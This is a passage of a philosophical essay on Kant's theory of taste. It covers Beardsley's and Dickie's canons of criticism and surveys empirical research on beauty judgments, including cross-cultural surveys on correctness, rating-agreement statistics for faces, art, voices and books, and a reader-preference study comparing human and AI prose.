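The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that criticism needs general principles, because a reason that supports a verdict on one work must have some bearing on others. According to Avcı, his *Aesthetics* (1958) sorts critics' reasons into three groups. Genetic reasons concern how the work came about, including what the artist intended. Beardsley rejects them because a work can fulfil the artist's intention and still be poor. Affective reasons report that the work moved or pleased someone. He finds them uninformative, since someone told that a play is moving still wants to know what in it is moving. That leaves objective reasons, which refer to features of the work itself.

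Beardsley knew that most features are merits in some works and defects in others. Exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, and its absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. But he thought that unity, complexity and intensity are merits in every kind of art. Other reasons depend on these three. For example, a critic may fault a play for covering thirty years, on the ground that such a long action lacks unity. Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale* skips sixteen years between two acts, but Beardsley need not condemn it, because the gap is a defect only if it destroys the play's unity. He also did not think that a single merit makes a work good. Avcı describes Beardsley's canons as general tendencies, not universal rules.

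George Dickie, another American philosopher, later defended a more careful version in *Evaluating Art* (1988). He held that a feature such as unity is always valuable *in isolation from the work's other features*. This deals with many counterexamples, such as the rows of pepper plants that charmed Marsden in Sumatra. They are highly unified, but Kant thought that they would soon become boring. Dickie can say that the unity is still a merit, but that the garden offers too little else. However, his claim is difficult to test because we never meet unity in isolation. When unity seems to make a poem worse, Dickie can always attribute the damage to its combination with something else.

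This view conflicts with Sibley's less than it appears to. Sibley's list of aesthetic terms begins with "unified", so on his account seeing that a work is unified takes taste. He denies in *Aesthetic Concepts* that such qualities follow from non-aesthetic features. Beardsley and Dickie claim that these qualities count in favour of a work that has them. Sibley says in a footnote that he would reject criteria of that kind too, but he treats this as a separate question and does not argue the point there. One could therefore accept that unity is always a merit and still hold that nobody can prove a poem unified by listing its rhymes. Critics would then have a true general premise, but they would need taste to apply it to a particular poem, and an opponent could reject their conclusion by denying that the poem is unified.

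To explain why his three features matter, Beardsley says that works of art are good insofar as they produce aesthetic experience, which is itself unified, complex and intense. Avcı objects that this leaves out the feeling essential to a judgment of taste. The objection has some force, because a person could apply the canons competently to a poem, give it high marks and take no pleasure in it. Kant would say that this person has not yet judged the poem's beauty. Beardsley would be satisfied to have shown that the poem is good, and he may not have wanted to show more.

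Withof's line satisfies these canons well. A single verb unites the sunrise with the calm of a good person, the comparison brings together light, water and character, and one quiet mood runs through the whole. But the line about the tap also joins different things by a single verb, and it may be more intense. Beardsley could grant it some merit as comic verse, which suggests that his canons measure success in general, not beauty in particular. The canons also do little to persuade a reader who dislikes Withof's line. She may accept that unity is always a merit but reply that this line has none, because the word "virtue" interrupts the description of a sunrise with moralizing. A critic who disagrees would have to return to Isenberg's and Sibley's methods, perhaps by reading the German aloud and asking her to listen for the second verb.

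## Surveys and experiments on how people judge beauty

Kant supports his account of beauty partly by describing how people talk. He thinks it ridiculous to call a poem "beautiful for me", and says that people never doubt that someone can claim everyone's agreement about beauty (§§7–8, 5:212–214). He did not test these claims by asking people, but philosophers began to do so in the 2010s. Psychologists have also studied what people feel when they find something beautiful.

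### Asking who is right

In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, Cova and Pain (2012) tested an argument for aesthetic realism, the view that beauty is a property things have regardless of what anyone feels about them. Realists such as Nick Zangwill argue that ordinary people treat verdicts on beauty as right or wrong, and that realism best explains this. Kant was not a realist, but he started from the same assumption about ordinary people.

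Thirty people in Paris, with an average age of 22, read fifteen short stories about Agathe and Ulrich, two friends from different cultures. In one story the friends hear a nightingale. Agathe calls its singing beautiful, and Ulrich says it definitely isn't. The participants could answer that only one friend was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong, because "it makes no sense to speak in terms of correctness in this situation" and everyone is entitled to his own opinion.

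Nine of the stories were about the beauty of works of art, natural things or people. Three others were about facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three were about likings, such as whether Brussels sprouts are good. Most participants thought one of the friends was wrong in the stories about facts. They rarely thought so in the stories about beauty, and their answers there did not differ significantly from those about likings. Another thirty people gave similar answers about ugliness. Cova and Pain then asked twenty more people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and to imagine someone who disagreed. Only two said that one person was right and the other wrong.

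These groups were small, and the last option combined two claims. The idea that Ulrich is entitled to his opinion appeared only in that option, and someone might agree with it while also thinking that he is deaf to the beauty of the nightingale. But people still said that somebody was wrong about Proust when the option was worded the same way.

Cova and Pain cite an experiment by the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley to answer another objection, that Agathe and Ulrich never compare two things. People might be readier to find a mistake in a comparison, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, which Hume thought absurd. Goodwin and Darley asked participants whether statements were true, false, or just an opinion or attitude. The last answer was chosen by 84 per cent for the statement that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, and by 96 per cent for the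 statement that Miles Davis was a better musician than Britney Spears.

### Nineteen countries

Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, dropped the remark about entitlement and questioned 2,392 people in nineteen countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Their title adapts the proverb that there is no disputing about taste, which Kant discusses in §56. Each respondent first described something they found very beautiful. They then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all, and chose the best description of the situation:

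- "One of you is correct while the other is not" (7 per cent chose this).
- "Both of you are correct" (41 per cent).
- "Neither is correct. It makes no sense to talk about correctness in this situation" (52 per cent).

The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. The last figure comes from only two hundred students, half in India and half in Indonesia. Most East Asians (54 per cent) said that both people were correct, while most South Americans (68.8 per cent) said that correctness makes no sense here. People who chose the first answer were also less sure of it. They reported an average certainty of 79 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the second answer and 91 per cent for the third.

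Philosophers seem to think differently. In an earlier survey of the profession, 41 per cent called aesthetic value objective and 34.5 per cent called it subjective. Among Cova and colleagues' respondents who had chosen to specialise in philosophy, 17 per cent said that one person was correct and the other was not, a larger share than in the whole sample but still a small minority. Cova and colleagues suspect that specialists in aesthetics have mistaken their own attitude for common sense. The suspicion also applies to Kant, whose only evidence in §7 is a few examples he made up.

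One objection to the survey's wording is that if I say I find a painting beautiful and you say you don't, we may both be correct, because each of us is reporting our own response. To see how much this mattered, Cova and colleagues gave 214 Americans a story about a disagreement over either the shape of a distant tower or the beauty of a painting. They gave another 103 a version in which the speakers talk about the painting itself rather than how they find it. They also asked whether one person was saying something true and the other something false.

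| What the first speaker says | One is correct, the other is not | One says something true, the other something false |
|---|---|---|
| "I think that this tower is round" | 70.2% | 64.9% |
| "I find this painting very beautiful" | 13% | 12% |
| "This painting is beautiful" | 23.3% | 24% |

Almost a third of people would not say that somebody was mistaken about the shape of a tower, so the question evidently confuses some of them. Replacing "I find" with "is" raised the share who said someone was mistaken by about ten percentage points. The main survey used "I find", so its figure of 7 per cent is probably too low. Even with "is", about three-quarters of respondents would not say that either person was wrong about the painting.

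### What the answers count against

These results are a problem for §7. The 41 per cent who said that both people were correct accepted something close to "beautiful for me", apparently without finding it ridiculous. The 52 per cent who said that it makes no sense to talk about correctness questioned whether such judgments can be correct, a possibility that Kant says nobody questions. Kant could reply that these people should not have used the word "beautiful", but he would then be recommending a use of the word and could no longer support his theory by pointing out how everyone already talks.

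The surveys are weaker evidence about the demand for agreement itself. Suppose a woman lends her brother a book of poems she loves, asks him twice whether he has read it, and is hurt when he says it did nothing for him. If a researcher asked her whether her brother was "incorrect", she might well say no. Her answer would reflect her considered opinion about taste, while Kant is describing what she did when she urged him to read the book. On Guyer's reading, she predicts that her brother would enjoy the poems in ideal circumstances, and on Williams's reading, she invites him to try. She could do either without thinking that he had made a mistake. The surveys also gave respondents no way to say that the other person *should* find the thing beautiful, or was missing something.

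Respondents may also have been repeating a theory of taste they had picked up. The French philosopher Roger Pouivet suspects that Western students hold a superficial relativism of this kind. The wide range of countries in the later survey makes this explanation less likely. Cova and colleagues also gave respondents three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people think past their first reaction. Of those who solved none, 10.9 per cent said that one person was correct and the other was not, compared with 4.8 per cent of those who solved all three. This also counts against the explanation, because if people denied correctness only for lack of thought, those who solved all three should have denied it less often. However, some of those who failed the puzzles may have been answering at random.

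Cova and colleagues add that anyone who believes people are tacitly committed to correctness has to explain why people deny it when asked. Kant's remark in §56 about people who defend themselves by saying "everyone has their own taste" is a partial explanation, but it doesn't fit the survey well, because the respondents were excusing a stranger for disliking something they themselves loved. Tolerance or good manners would explain their answers better.

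People might argue about beauty even if they don't believe that verdicts on it can be correct. Cova and Pain compare such arguments to explaining a pun. Once a friend understands the pun, she may laugh, and the person who explained it need not think she was wrong not to laugh before. Cova and colleagues suggest that talk of good and bad taste may be about character. Many people think it bad taste to enjoy a racist joke, for example, because of what the enjoyment reveals about a person. These explanations are plausible, and they show that arguing about beauty does not prove that people believe in correct verdicts. People might still demand something of one another, however. To find out, researchers could watch friends who disagree about a film and friends who disagree about an ice cream, and record how often they try to persuade or reproach each other.

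### Beautiful to everyone

In *Beauty, the feeling*, Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli (2021) asked people about the experience of beauty rather than about correctness. They ran ten online experiments with 851 participants in the United States, Britain and India. In the first two, 192 Americans looked at photographs and paintings or listened to hit songs, and answered twelve questions about each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The questions included how much beauty they felt and whether the image was beautiful to everyone.

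Brielmann and colleagues then used the other eleven ratings to predict the beauty rating. With the rest held constant, each additional point for being beautiful to everyone went with a beauty rating 0.23 points higher. The figures for pleasure and for wanting the experience to continue were similar, at 0.21 and 0.20, while surprise made no difference. Together the eleven ratings accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in beauty ratings.

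Brielmann and colleagues also scored seven philosophers by how strongly each had linked beauty to these eleven features. Kant's scores matched the survey best, with a correlation of 0.74, and Plato's came next with 0.46. These correlations are limited evidence because each compares only eleven pairs of numbers, and the researchers assigned the philosophers' scores using their own judgment.

The question about everyone is also a poor measure of what Kant meant, because it is about whether everyone *does* agree, not whether everyone *should*. A participant could rate a sunset at 7 because she has never met anyone who disliked one. Brielmann and colleagues explain Kant's universality as the feeling that people who disagree are wrong and ought to see the beauty too, but they did not ask about that feeling. They also told participants, in instructions printed in their supplementary material, that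 there were no right or wrong answers. This is normal in an opinion survey, but awkward in one meant to measure whether people think others ought to agree.

A comparison with relief raises another doubt. In later experiments, participants recalled an experience of either intense beauty or intense relief, and said whether it would be beautiful, or a relief, to everyone. The two groups gave similar answers, although relief scored lower on almost everything else, including pleasure. For Kant, the claim to everyone's agreement distinguishes the beautiful from other pleasures. But someone who remembers hearing that a tumour was harmless may say this would be a relief to everyone because anyone in her place would have felt the same. She is predicting how other people would feel, and the beauty group may have been doing that too.

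At the end of every experiment, participants said whether they could name an object that everyone finds beautiful. About 56 per cent said they could, and most of these named something in nature, such as flowers or the sky. In the survey by Cova and colleagues, only 7 per cent said that when two people disagreed about whether something was beautiful, one of them was incorrect. The samples differ, but the results are compatible. Many people seem to believe that some things please everybody, as Kant's host pleases his guests, without believing that anyone who is not pleased is mistaken.

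### Does beauty require thought?

In *Beauty Requires Thought* (2017), Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli tested two claims that they attributed to Kant: that feeling beauty requires thought, and that pleasures of the senses cannot be beautiful. Their participants looked at images, including some they had chosen themselves as beautiful, and also sucked a candy and touched a teddy bear. They reported how much pleasure they felt and whether they felt beauty. On some trials they also had to do a "two-back" task, in which people follow a series of items and respond whenever one matches the item two places before it. This leaves little attention for anything else.

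According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the distraction greatly reduced the beauty and pleasure that people got from things they otherwise enjoyed strongly, but not from less pleasant things. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that Kant was right that only the pleasure of beauty requires thought. They also found that strong pleasure was always beautiful, even when it came from a candy, and concluded that he was wrong to say that pleasures of the senses can't be beautiful.

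The second finding weakens the first. Showing that the pleasure of beauty has a special need for thought would require comparing it with an equally strong pleasure that is not beautiful. If all strong pleasures are beautiful, no such pleasure exists, and the distraction may have reduced strong pleasures of every kind. A dull picture is a poor comparison because it gives so little pleasure that a distraction can hardly reduce it.

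Luoto (2017), in a commentary on *Beauty Requires Thought*, objected that 55 per cent of participants in one experiment still found their chosen image definitely beautiful while doing the memory task. This shows that people can feel beauty while partly distracted, but they may still have been thinking about the image. Luoto also pointed out that people can judge a face's attractiveness after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and that babies of two or three months look longer at attractive faces. For Kant, such responses need not be judgments of taste, because a baby who stares at a face is not claiming that others should agree.

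In a further reply, Bluehm (2018), in *Commentary*, corrected Brielmann and Pelli's account of Kant. They had described free play as between sensation and understanding, but Kant says it is between imagination and understanding. They had also cited his early *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764) for the view that beauty requires thought but sensuous pleasure does not, and Bluehm found no such claim there. In that essay Kant calls beauty agreeable and says that it charms and touches us, terms he later contrasts with beauty.

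Bluehm thinks both sides may be right because they are studying different things. Luoto's evidence concerns attraction that serves a purpose, such as finding a mate, while Brielmann and Pelli studied reflection on how a thing looks. The distinction is helpful, but "thought" is still a loose name for free play, which is not ordinary thinking with concepts. A person who does badly when a memory task distracts her may have lost the free play, or just the ability to concentrate on the picture.

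The results for the candy are easier to interpret. On those trials, 37 per cent of participants said they had definitely felt beauty. According to Bluehm, most of them explained that sucking candy had a personal meaning, such as a happy childhood memory. Kant would call that a private condition and deny that these participants had made a pure judgment of taste. The experiment doesn't refute him, but it shows that people readily call a thing beautiful for reasons he would exclude. A researcher who sees only the answer "definitely yes" can't tell which kind of reason the participant had.

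In a later study from the same laboratory, *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) showed 21 people images for between one and thirty seconds, or gave them a candy, and had them rate their pleasure continuously during that time and for a minute afterwards. Neither the pleasure nor the feeling of beauty depended on how long the experience lasted. This is slightly surprising given Kant's remark that we linger over beautiful things. But he is explaining why people want to keep looking, and they may want to even if looking longer adds nothing to the pleasure.

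Kant's claim that judgments of taste rest on pleasure has better support. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, asked 757 people to rate the beauty of images from a set of 900 that others had already rated for pleasantness. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.75). Participants who generally have trouble feeling pleasure gave somewhat lower ratings to images that people normally find beautiful (a correlation of about −0.3). There would be less reason to expect these lower ratings if people could judge beauty without feeling anything.

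There is also a little evidence about free play itself. Psychologists often explain beauty by "fluency", or how easily the mind takes a thing in. On this theory, people like symmetrical, familiar and clear things because they are easy to process. *A volitional account of aesthetic experience* (2024) describes the theory this way and calls it "curiously simplistic". Kant would probably agree, given what he says about the pepper garden. In one part of *Beauty, the feeling*, 186 participants rated images and songs on questions drawn from psychological theories. They found things more beautiful when varied elements came together in harmony, but ease of understanding made no reliable difference. This result fits Kant's description better than the fluency theory, although people may not notice how easily they have taken something in.

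### Liking without wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking a thing from wanting it. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) mentions a description of the aesthetic attitude as "liking" without "wanting", which is close to Kant's idea of disinterested pleasure. Finding that people want the things they find beautiful would not be enough to refute this idea, because the pleasure might be what makes them want those things. That would count only against Kant's stronger claim that the pleasure produces no interest.

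*Beauty, the feeling* contains the most direct questions about desire. Participants said whether they felt "content, purely contemplative, free of desire", and also whether they felt "longing, unfulfilled desire". Both answers went with slightly higher beauty ratings, which rose by 0.07 points for each extra point on the first question and 0.04 for each extra point on the second. If beauty required the absence of desire, one would expect ratings to rise with the first answer and fall with the second. The result is partly due to the wording of the first question, which asks about contentment and contemplation together, although a person can be content without being contemplative. Wanting to keep looking was much more strongly connected with beauty than either answer, which fits Kant's remark about lingering. "Wanting" is therefore too broad a word for his purpose, since it covers both a visitor's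 wish to stay in front of a painting and a dealer's wish to sell it.

Other researchers have looked for signs of disinterest in people's behavior. *Aesthetic appreciation of musical intervals* (2019) starts from Kant's definition of taste and connects the enjoyment of musical intervals with closer attention and inhibited movement. This fits the idea that someone absorbed in a beautiful sound stops preparing to act. But keeping still is not a reliable sign of disinterest, since a cat waiting to catch a mouse also keeps still.

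Brain scans have not separated the two kinds of pleasure either. In *Neuroaesthetics and the Trouble with Beauty*, Conway and Rehding (2013) discuss a study that linked all experiences of beauty to activity in one region, the medial orbitofrontal cortex. They object that the same region is active when people assign values to options without considering beauty. They call for experiments that can distinguish a response to beauty from a decision such as which juice to have for lunch, which is very nearly Kant's distinction between the beautiful and the agreeable. They also warn that people sorting a limited set of pictures may not find any of them truly beautiful, in which case the experiment measures only their preferences.

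A better test would change how much people want a thing and see whether their judgment of its beauty changes too. Kant suggests this idea when he says that hungry people enjoy anything edible, and that one can tell who has taste only once their need is satisfied (§5, 5:210). Researchers could show people pictures of elaborate cakes before and after lunch. If the cakes looked less delicious after lunch but just as beautiful, the judgment of beauty would not have depended on appetite. If both ratings fell, participants would have been reporting an interest even when they rated the cakes' beauty.

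### From the description to the right

All this evidence concerns Kant's description of what people feel and claim when they find something beautiful. It cannot directly establish whether they are entitled to demand agreement. Even if all 2,392 respondents had said that the person who disagreed with them was incorrect, they might all have been wrong. Their actual answers do not rule out such a right either, just as tenants can be entitled to the return of a deposit even if most of them have never heard of the rule.

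Cova and Pain go further and think that philosophers since Kant have been working on a false problem, trying to explain how people can claim universal validity for their feelings when people make no such claim. This goes too far, since the surveys were about correctness and left out most of what Kant calls a demand. Also, when the question was put in the plainest terms, about a quarter of American participants did say that somebody was wrong.

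But the surveys do make one defence of Kant harder. Rind suggests that the Deduction works best as an explanation of a right we already accept, but many people, when asked, do not accept it. A defender of Kant must give them some reason to think the right exists before explaining it.

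## Rating studies: how far people agree and what an average records

Cova and colleagues asked people how they interpreted a disagreement about beauty, while other researchers have measured how much people disagree. These researchers ask many people to score the same faces, pictures or poems, often from 1 to 7, and calculate how closely the scores match. Their studies show what an average of people's ratings contains and leaves out. They do not try to establish that anyone *should* agree, which Kant says votes cannot do.

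### What goes into a rating

Suppose a group of readers rates a set of poems, and the average of all their ratings is 4. One reader, Anna, gives a 4 to a poem about a harbour. Her rating may be the sum of several things:

- 4, the average of all the ratings
- plus 1, because readers in general like this poem more than most of the others (the object effect)
- plus 0.5, because Anna gives every poem half a point more than other readers do (her leniency)
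- minus 2, because this particular poem does less for her than for other people (the person-by-object effect)
- plus 0.5, because she happened to be in a good mood (noise)

The object effects make up shared taste, and the person-by-object effects make up private taste. Researchers can't separate the two from a single rating, but with many readers and many poems, they can estimate how much each makes the ratings vary. They express this as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

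If Anna rates each poem only once, researchers can't distinguish her dislike of the harbour poem from her mood that day. They ask her to rate the poems again, perhaps a week later, then attribute whatever recurs to her taste and treat the rest as noise. The second set of ratings also gives a ceiling for agreement between people, since they are unlikely to agree with one another more than with themselves. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated the gender of unfamiliar faces twice. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so they shared nearly all of their stable judgments. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so private standards may play a much larger part in those judgments.

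Leniency is harder to classify. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, give the example of three items that most people rate 3, 4 and 5 but one person rates 1, 2 and 3. That person may use the scale differently, or may like all three less. Researchers who only want to know which items people prefer can ignore the difference. But Kant is concerned with whether a thing is beautiful, not with how it ranks. Someone who finds almost nothing beautiful disagrees with someone who finds most things beautiful, even if they rank poems in the same order.

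### A dependable average of divided tastes

Suppose researchers have removed leniency from the ratings. The remaining variance is 1.0 for shared taste, 1.0 for private taste and 0.5 for noise, or 2.5 in total. Several results follow:

- Two readers' ratings correlate at 1.0/2.5 = 0.40, because they have only shared taste in common.
- One reader's ratings on two occasions correlate at (1.0 + 1.0)/2.5 = 0.80, because private taste recurs as well.
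- The average of 25 readers has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1.5/25), or about 0.94. If another 25 readers of the same sort rated the poems, the two averages would correlate at 0.94.
- Shared taste correlates with one reader's stable taste at only 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The average is so dependable because private taste and noise differ from reader to reader and largely cancel out. Their combined variance is 1.5 in one person's ratings but only 0.06 in the average of 25 readers' ratings, while the variance of shared taste remains 1.0. Averaging removes a reader's lasting preferences, such as a love of sea poems, in the same way as it removes accidental errors, such as a slip of the mouse.

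If tastes follow a bell curve, the last figure implies that a reader's stable preference between two randomly chosen poems will differ from the shared one about a quarter of the time. Two readers' stable preferences will conflict about a third of the time. Asking a thousand readers instead of 25 would make the average more precise, but it would not bring Anna's taste any closer to it.

Now suppose that readers have no private taste and that noise has a variance of 1.5. Two readers' ratings still correlate at 0.40, and the average of 25 readers still has a reliability of 0.94. But these readers all have the same taste and rate carelessly, whereas the earlier readers had settled differences in taste. Someone who sees only the average, or even every reader's first ratings, cannot tell the two groups apart. Doing so takes a second set of ratings from the same readers, because the correlation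 between one reader's two sets is 0.80 in the first group and 0.40 in the second.

### Faces and abstract paintings

Psychologists often report the reliability of an average as Cronbach's alpha. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a high alpha does not show that any two of them agree. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that experts on facial attractiveness had misread alpha and so given the impression that people largely share their standards. In three experiments with different sets of faces and raters, he found that private taste affected ratings about as much as shared taste did. According to Carbon (2023), in *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding*, the ratings of different people in Hönekopp's study correlated at about 0.42, and repeated ratings by the same person at about 0.73. These figures are close to those in the example.

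Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with art. Ninety-five young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 men's faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for liking, and did so again a week later. About half of them rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation in the ratings | Abstract paintings | Faces |
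|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Leaving aside differences in how leniently the women rated overall, private taste made up 74 per cent of their stable taste in paintings and 36 per cent of their stable taste in faces. Alpha for the paintings was 0.92, even though any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. These figures imply that the shared ranking of the paintings would correlate at about 0.5 with one woman's stable taste. A gallery could rely on that ranking to predict what the next group of Viennese students would like on average, but it would be a poor guide to any one student's preferences.

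The percentages also depend on which pictures are used. Leder and colleagues included both liked and disliked images because a set of equally good ones would make private taste look more important than it is. For the same reason, judges of a poetry competition may agree about which entries to discard and then disagree about the shortlist, even though their tastes have not changed.

The other half of the women rated the same images by what they thought people in general would like. Their average ratings of the faces correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with those of the women who rated by their own taste, but the correlation for the paintings was only 0.64. These women evidently knew which faces other people found attractive, but had a much weaker idea of which paintings other people liked. They also guessed that others would like the paintings an average of 0.7 points more than the first group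 did.

This is awkward for Guyer's view that someone who calls a painting beautiful predicts that everyone would enjoy it in ideal circumstances. If people are poor at predicting what others do like, they may be no better at predicting what others would like in conditions nobody has observed. Guyer could reply that such predictions are often wrong and that Kant expects mistakes. But someone who knows they are often wrong has less reason to make one with confidence.

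### Landscapes, buildings and voices

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, compared faces, natural landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and works of art. Each participant in the first experiment saw one of these categories. Bruder and colleagues recalculated the agreement from the published data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's:

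| Category | Agreement of one person with the average of the rest |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 |
| Works of art | 0.31 |

This measure gives higher figures than correlating two individuals, since an average contains less noise than one person's ratings. In the example of the 25 readers, a new reader's ratings would correlate at about 0.61 with the group's average but only at 0.40 with any one reader's ratings. The figure for art is therefore very low. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so carelessness does not explain the differences between categories. In a second experiment, the same participants rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings, and again agreed more about the landscapes.

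Vessel and colleagues think that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, so people learn to value similar features. In their view, buildings and paintings matter less uniformly, which leaves more room for personal experience. The results agree with Kant's choice of flowers and birdsong as the clearest cases of beauty, but the explanation does not support his theory, because it bases agreement on what faces and landscapes are good for. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that people generally favour landscapes with open views, water and signs of human use, which are also marks of a good place to live.

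In a second task, designed to measure wanting rather than liking, participants could keep a picture on the screen longer by rapidly pressing keys. Agreement followed much the same pattern as it had for liking, with the most for faces, less for landscapes, and very little for architecture and art. Kant allows that we linger over beautiful things, so the key-pressing need not express an interest in his sense. But the amount of agreement evidently does not distinguish pleasure in beauty from other kinds of attraction. People agreed most about faces, where sexual attraction is most likely to play a part.

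Later evidence gives the division between nature and culture mixed support. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used a film's visual features to predict how beautiful viewers would find each moment. The predictions carried over from one viewer to another, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film made from oil paintings, than for the documentary *Home*. Bruder and colleagues expected lullabies to produce more agreement than opera, because lullabies occur everywhere while operatic singing is a special technique with a special audience. They played 62 people recordings of 22 singers performing in different styles. But agreement was almost the same for lullabies (0.51) and opera (0.49), and lower for pop songs (0.40). What people have learned to listen for may matter more than how natural the sound is.

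### Pictures with the same average

Agreement about the beauty of everyday photographs falls between agreement about faces and agreement about paintings. In the study of 900 images described earlier, Brielmann and Pelli repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, and the halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976. The ratings of two individuals correlated at only about 0.40. Another 59 people rated a selection of the images twice. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that shared taste accounted for 19 per cent of the variance, private taste for 58 per cent and unrepeatable variation for 23 per cent.

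Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations, so these percentages make taste look more private than the method used in the table for faces and paintings would. In the poem example, shared taste accounts for 1.0 of a total variance of 2.5, or 40 per cent. The correlation between two readers is also 0.4, and squaring it would give only 16 per cent. Without the squaring, Brielmann and Pelli's data suggest that shared and private taste in these photographs are roughly equal. Their participants also gave both ratings on the same day, and some may have remembered their first answers, which would make noise look like private taste.

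These figures describe whole sets of images, but people may agree about one picture and disagree about the next. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, collected 182 pictures that people expected to cause disagreement about their beauty and 180 that they did not. Twenty-five people rated each collection. The researchers then chose four pictures from each collection, all with average ratings between 3.5 and 4.0. The disputed pictures showed a bull terrier, some tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef, and the undisputed ones showed a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house.

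Most people rated the undisputed pictures near the middle of the scale. Ratings of the disputed pictures tended to cluster at both ends, and a curve with two peaks fitted them better than a curve with one for every picture except the coral reef. The bull terrier averaged 3.5 and the house 3.6. The house's average was roughly what a typical person felt, but the dog's fell between the ratings of people who found it beautiful and those of people who did not.

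Pombo and colleagues picked these eight pictures as extreme cases, so the difference in disagreement between the two sets was likely to shrink with new raters, and it did. In the first group, the typical spread of ratings was 1.5 times as large for the disputed pictures as for the others. In the new group it was only about 1.2 times as large, though still reliably larger. The new participants also estimated the average and the spread of their own ratings for each set of four. They were fairly good at estimating the average (correlations of 0.74 and 0.64 with the true values), but their estimates of the spread were barely related to the true spread (0.18 and 0.09). If people cannot tell how much their own ratings vary, they are unlikely to guess from an average alone how much other people's ratings do.

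### Poems and prose

Ratings of writing also produce dependable averages. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues in which ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems, with an alpha of 0.83. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes an earlier finding of "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' poems, stories and essays. But an alpha of 0.83 for ten raters corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 between two of them. A creative poem also need not be beautiful. Researchers in this tradition define a work as creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. This definition makes creativity measurable, but it rules out the case of Kant's young poet, where most people might be wrong.

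Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and untrained readers of prose. The 28 trained readers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts writing programmes, and the 516 others were college-educated members of the public. They read pairs of excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others.

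The two groups also had opposite preferences. The trained readers strongly favoured the human writers, while the general readers favoured the AI, choosing it in 50 to 62 per cent of cases depending on the model. When the researchers used models further trained on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI, and kappa rose to 0.67 among the trained readers but only to 0.12 among the general readers. A 60 per cent majority over thousands of choices is dependable, even though two general readers agree hardly more often than they would by chance. If all the readers in the first comparison had been pooled and counted equally, the 516 general readers would have outvoted the 28 trained readers, and the result would have depended mainly on whom the researchers had recruited.

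Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to diverse tastes. This is plausible, but readers who skimmed the excerpts would have produced the same kappa, and the study asked nobody to judge the same pair twice. The trained readers may agree because they notice more in a paragraph, or because their teachers taught them to dislike the same things. Some of them had written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own.

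Agreement also depends on what readers judge. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), two readers evaluated each excerpt from a human and a machine translation of the same book. They tended to agree about the quality of particular passages but often preferred different translations overall. Kant's theory of art would suggest that readers can identify a clumsy sentence by rule but need taste to decide how much it spoils the whole.

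Critics and lay readers may also look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated how much weight each reader gave to various features of a story and sorted the readers into two groups by these weights. Most of the literary critics fell into one group and most of the lay readers into the other. But the critics and lay readers came from different datasets, with different stories, so some of the contrast may be due to what they read.

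The largest of these studies, *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025), found the least agreement. It analysed 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books by 67,012 Goodreads users. Differences between books accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variance in ratings, and differences between readers for 30 per cent. Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that a stranger's opinion is worth nothing to someone looking for an enjoyable book, and that "extreme perspectivism" about literary quality is justifiable.

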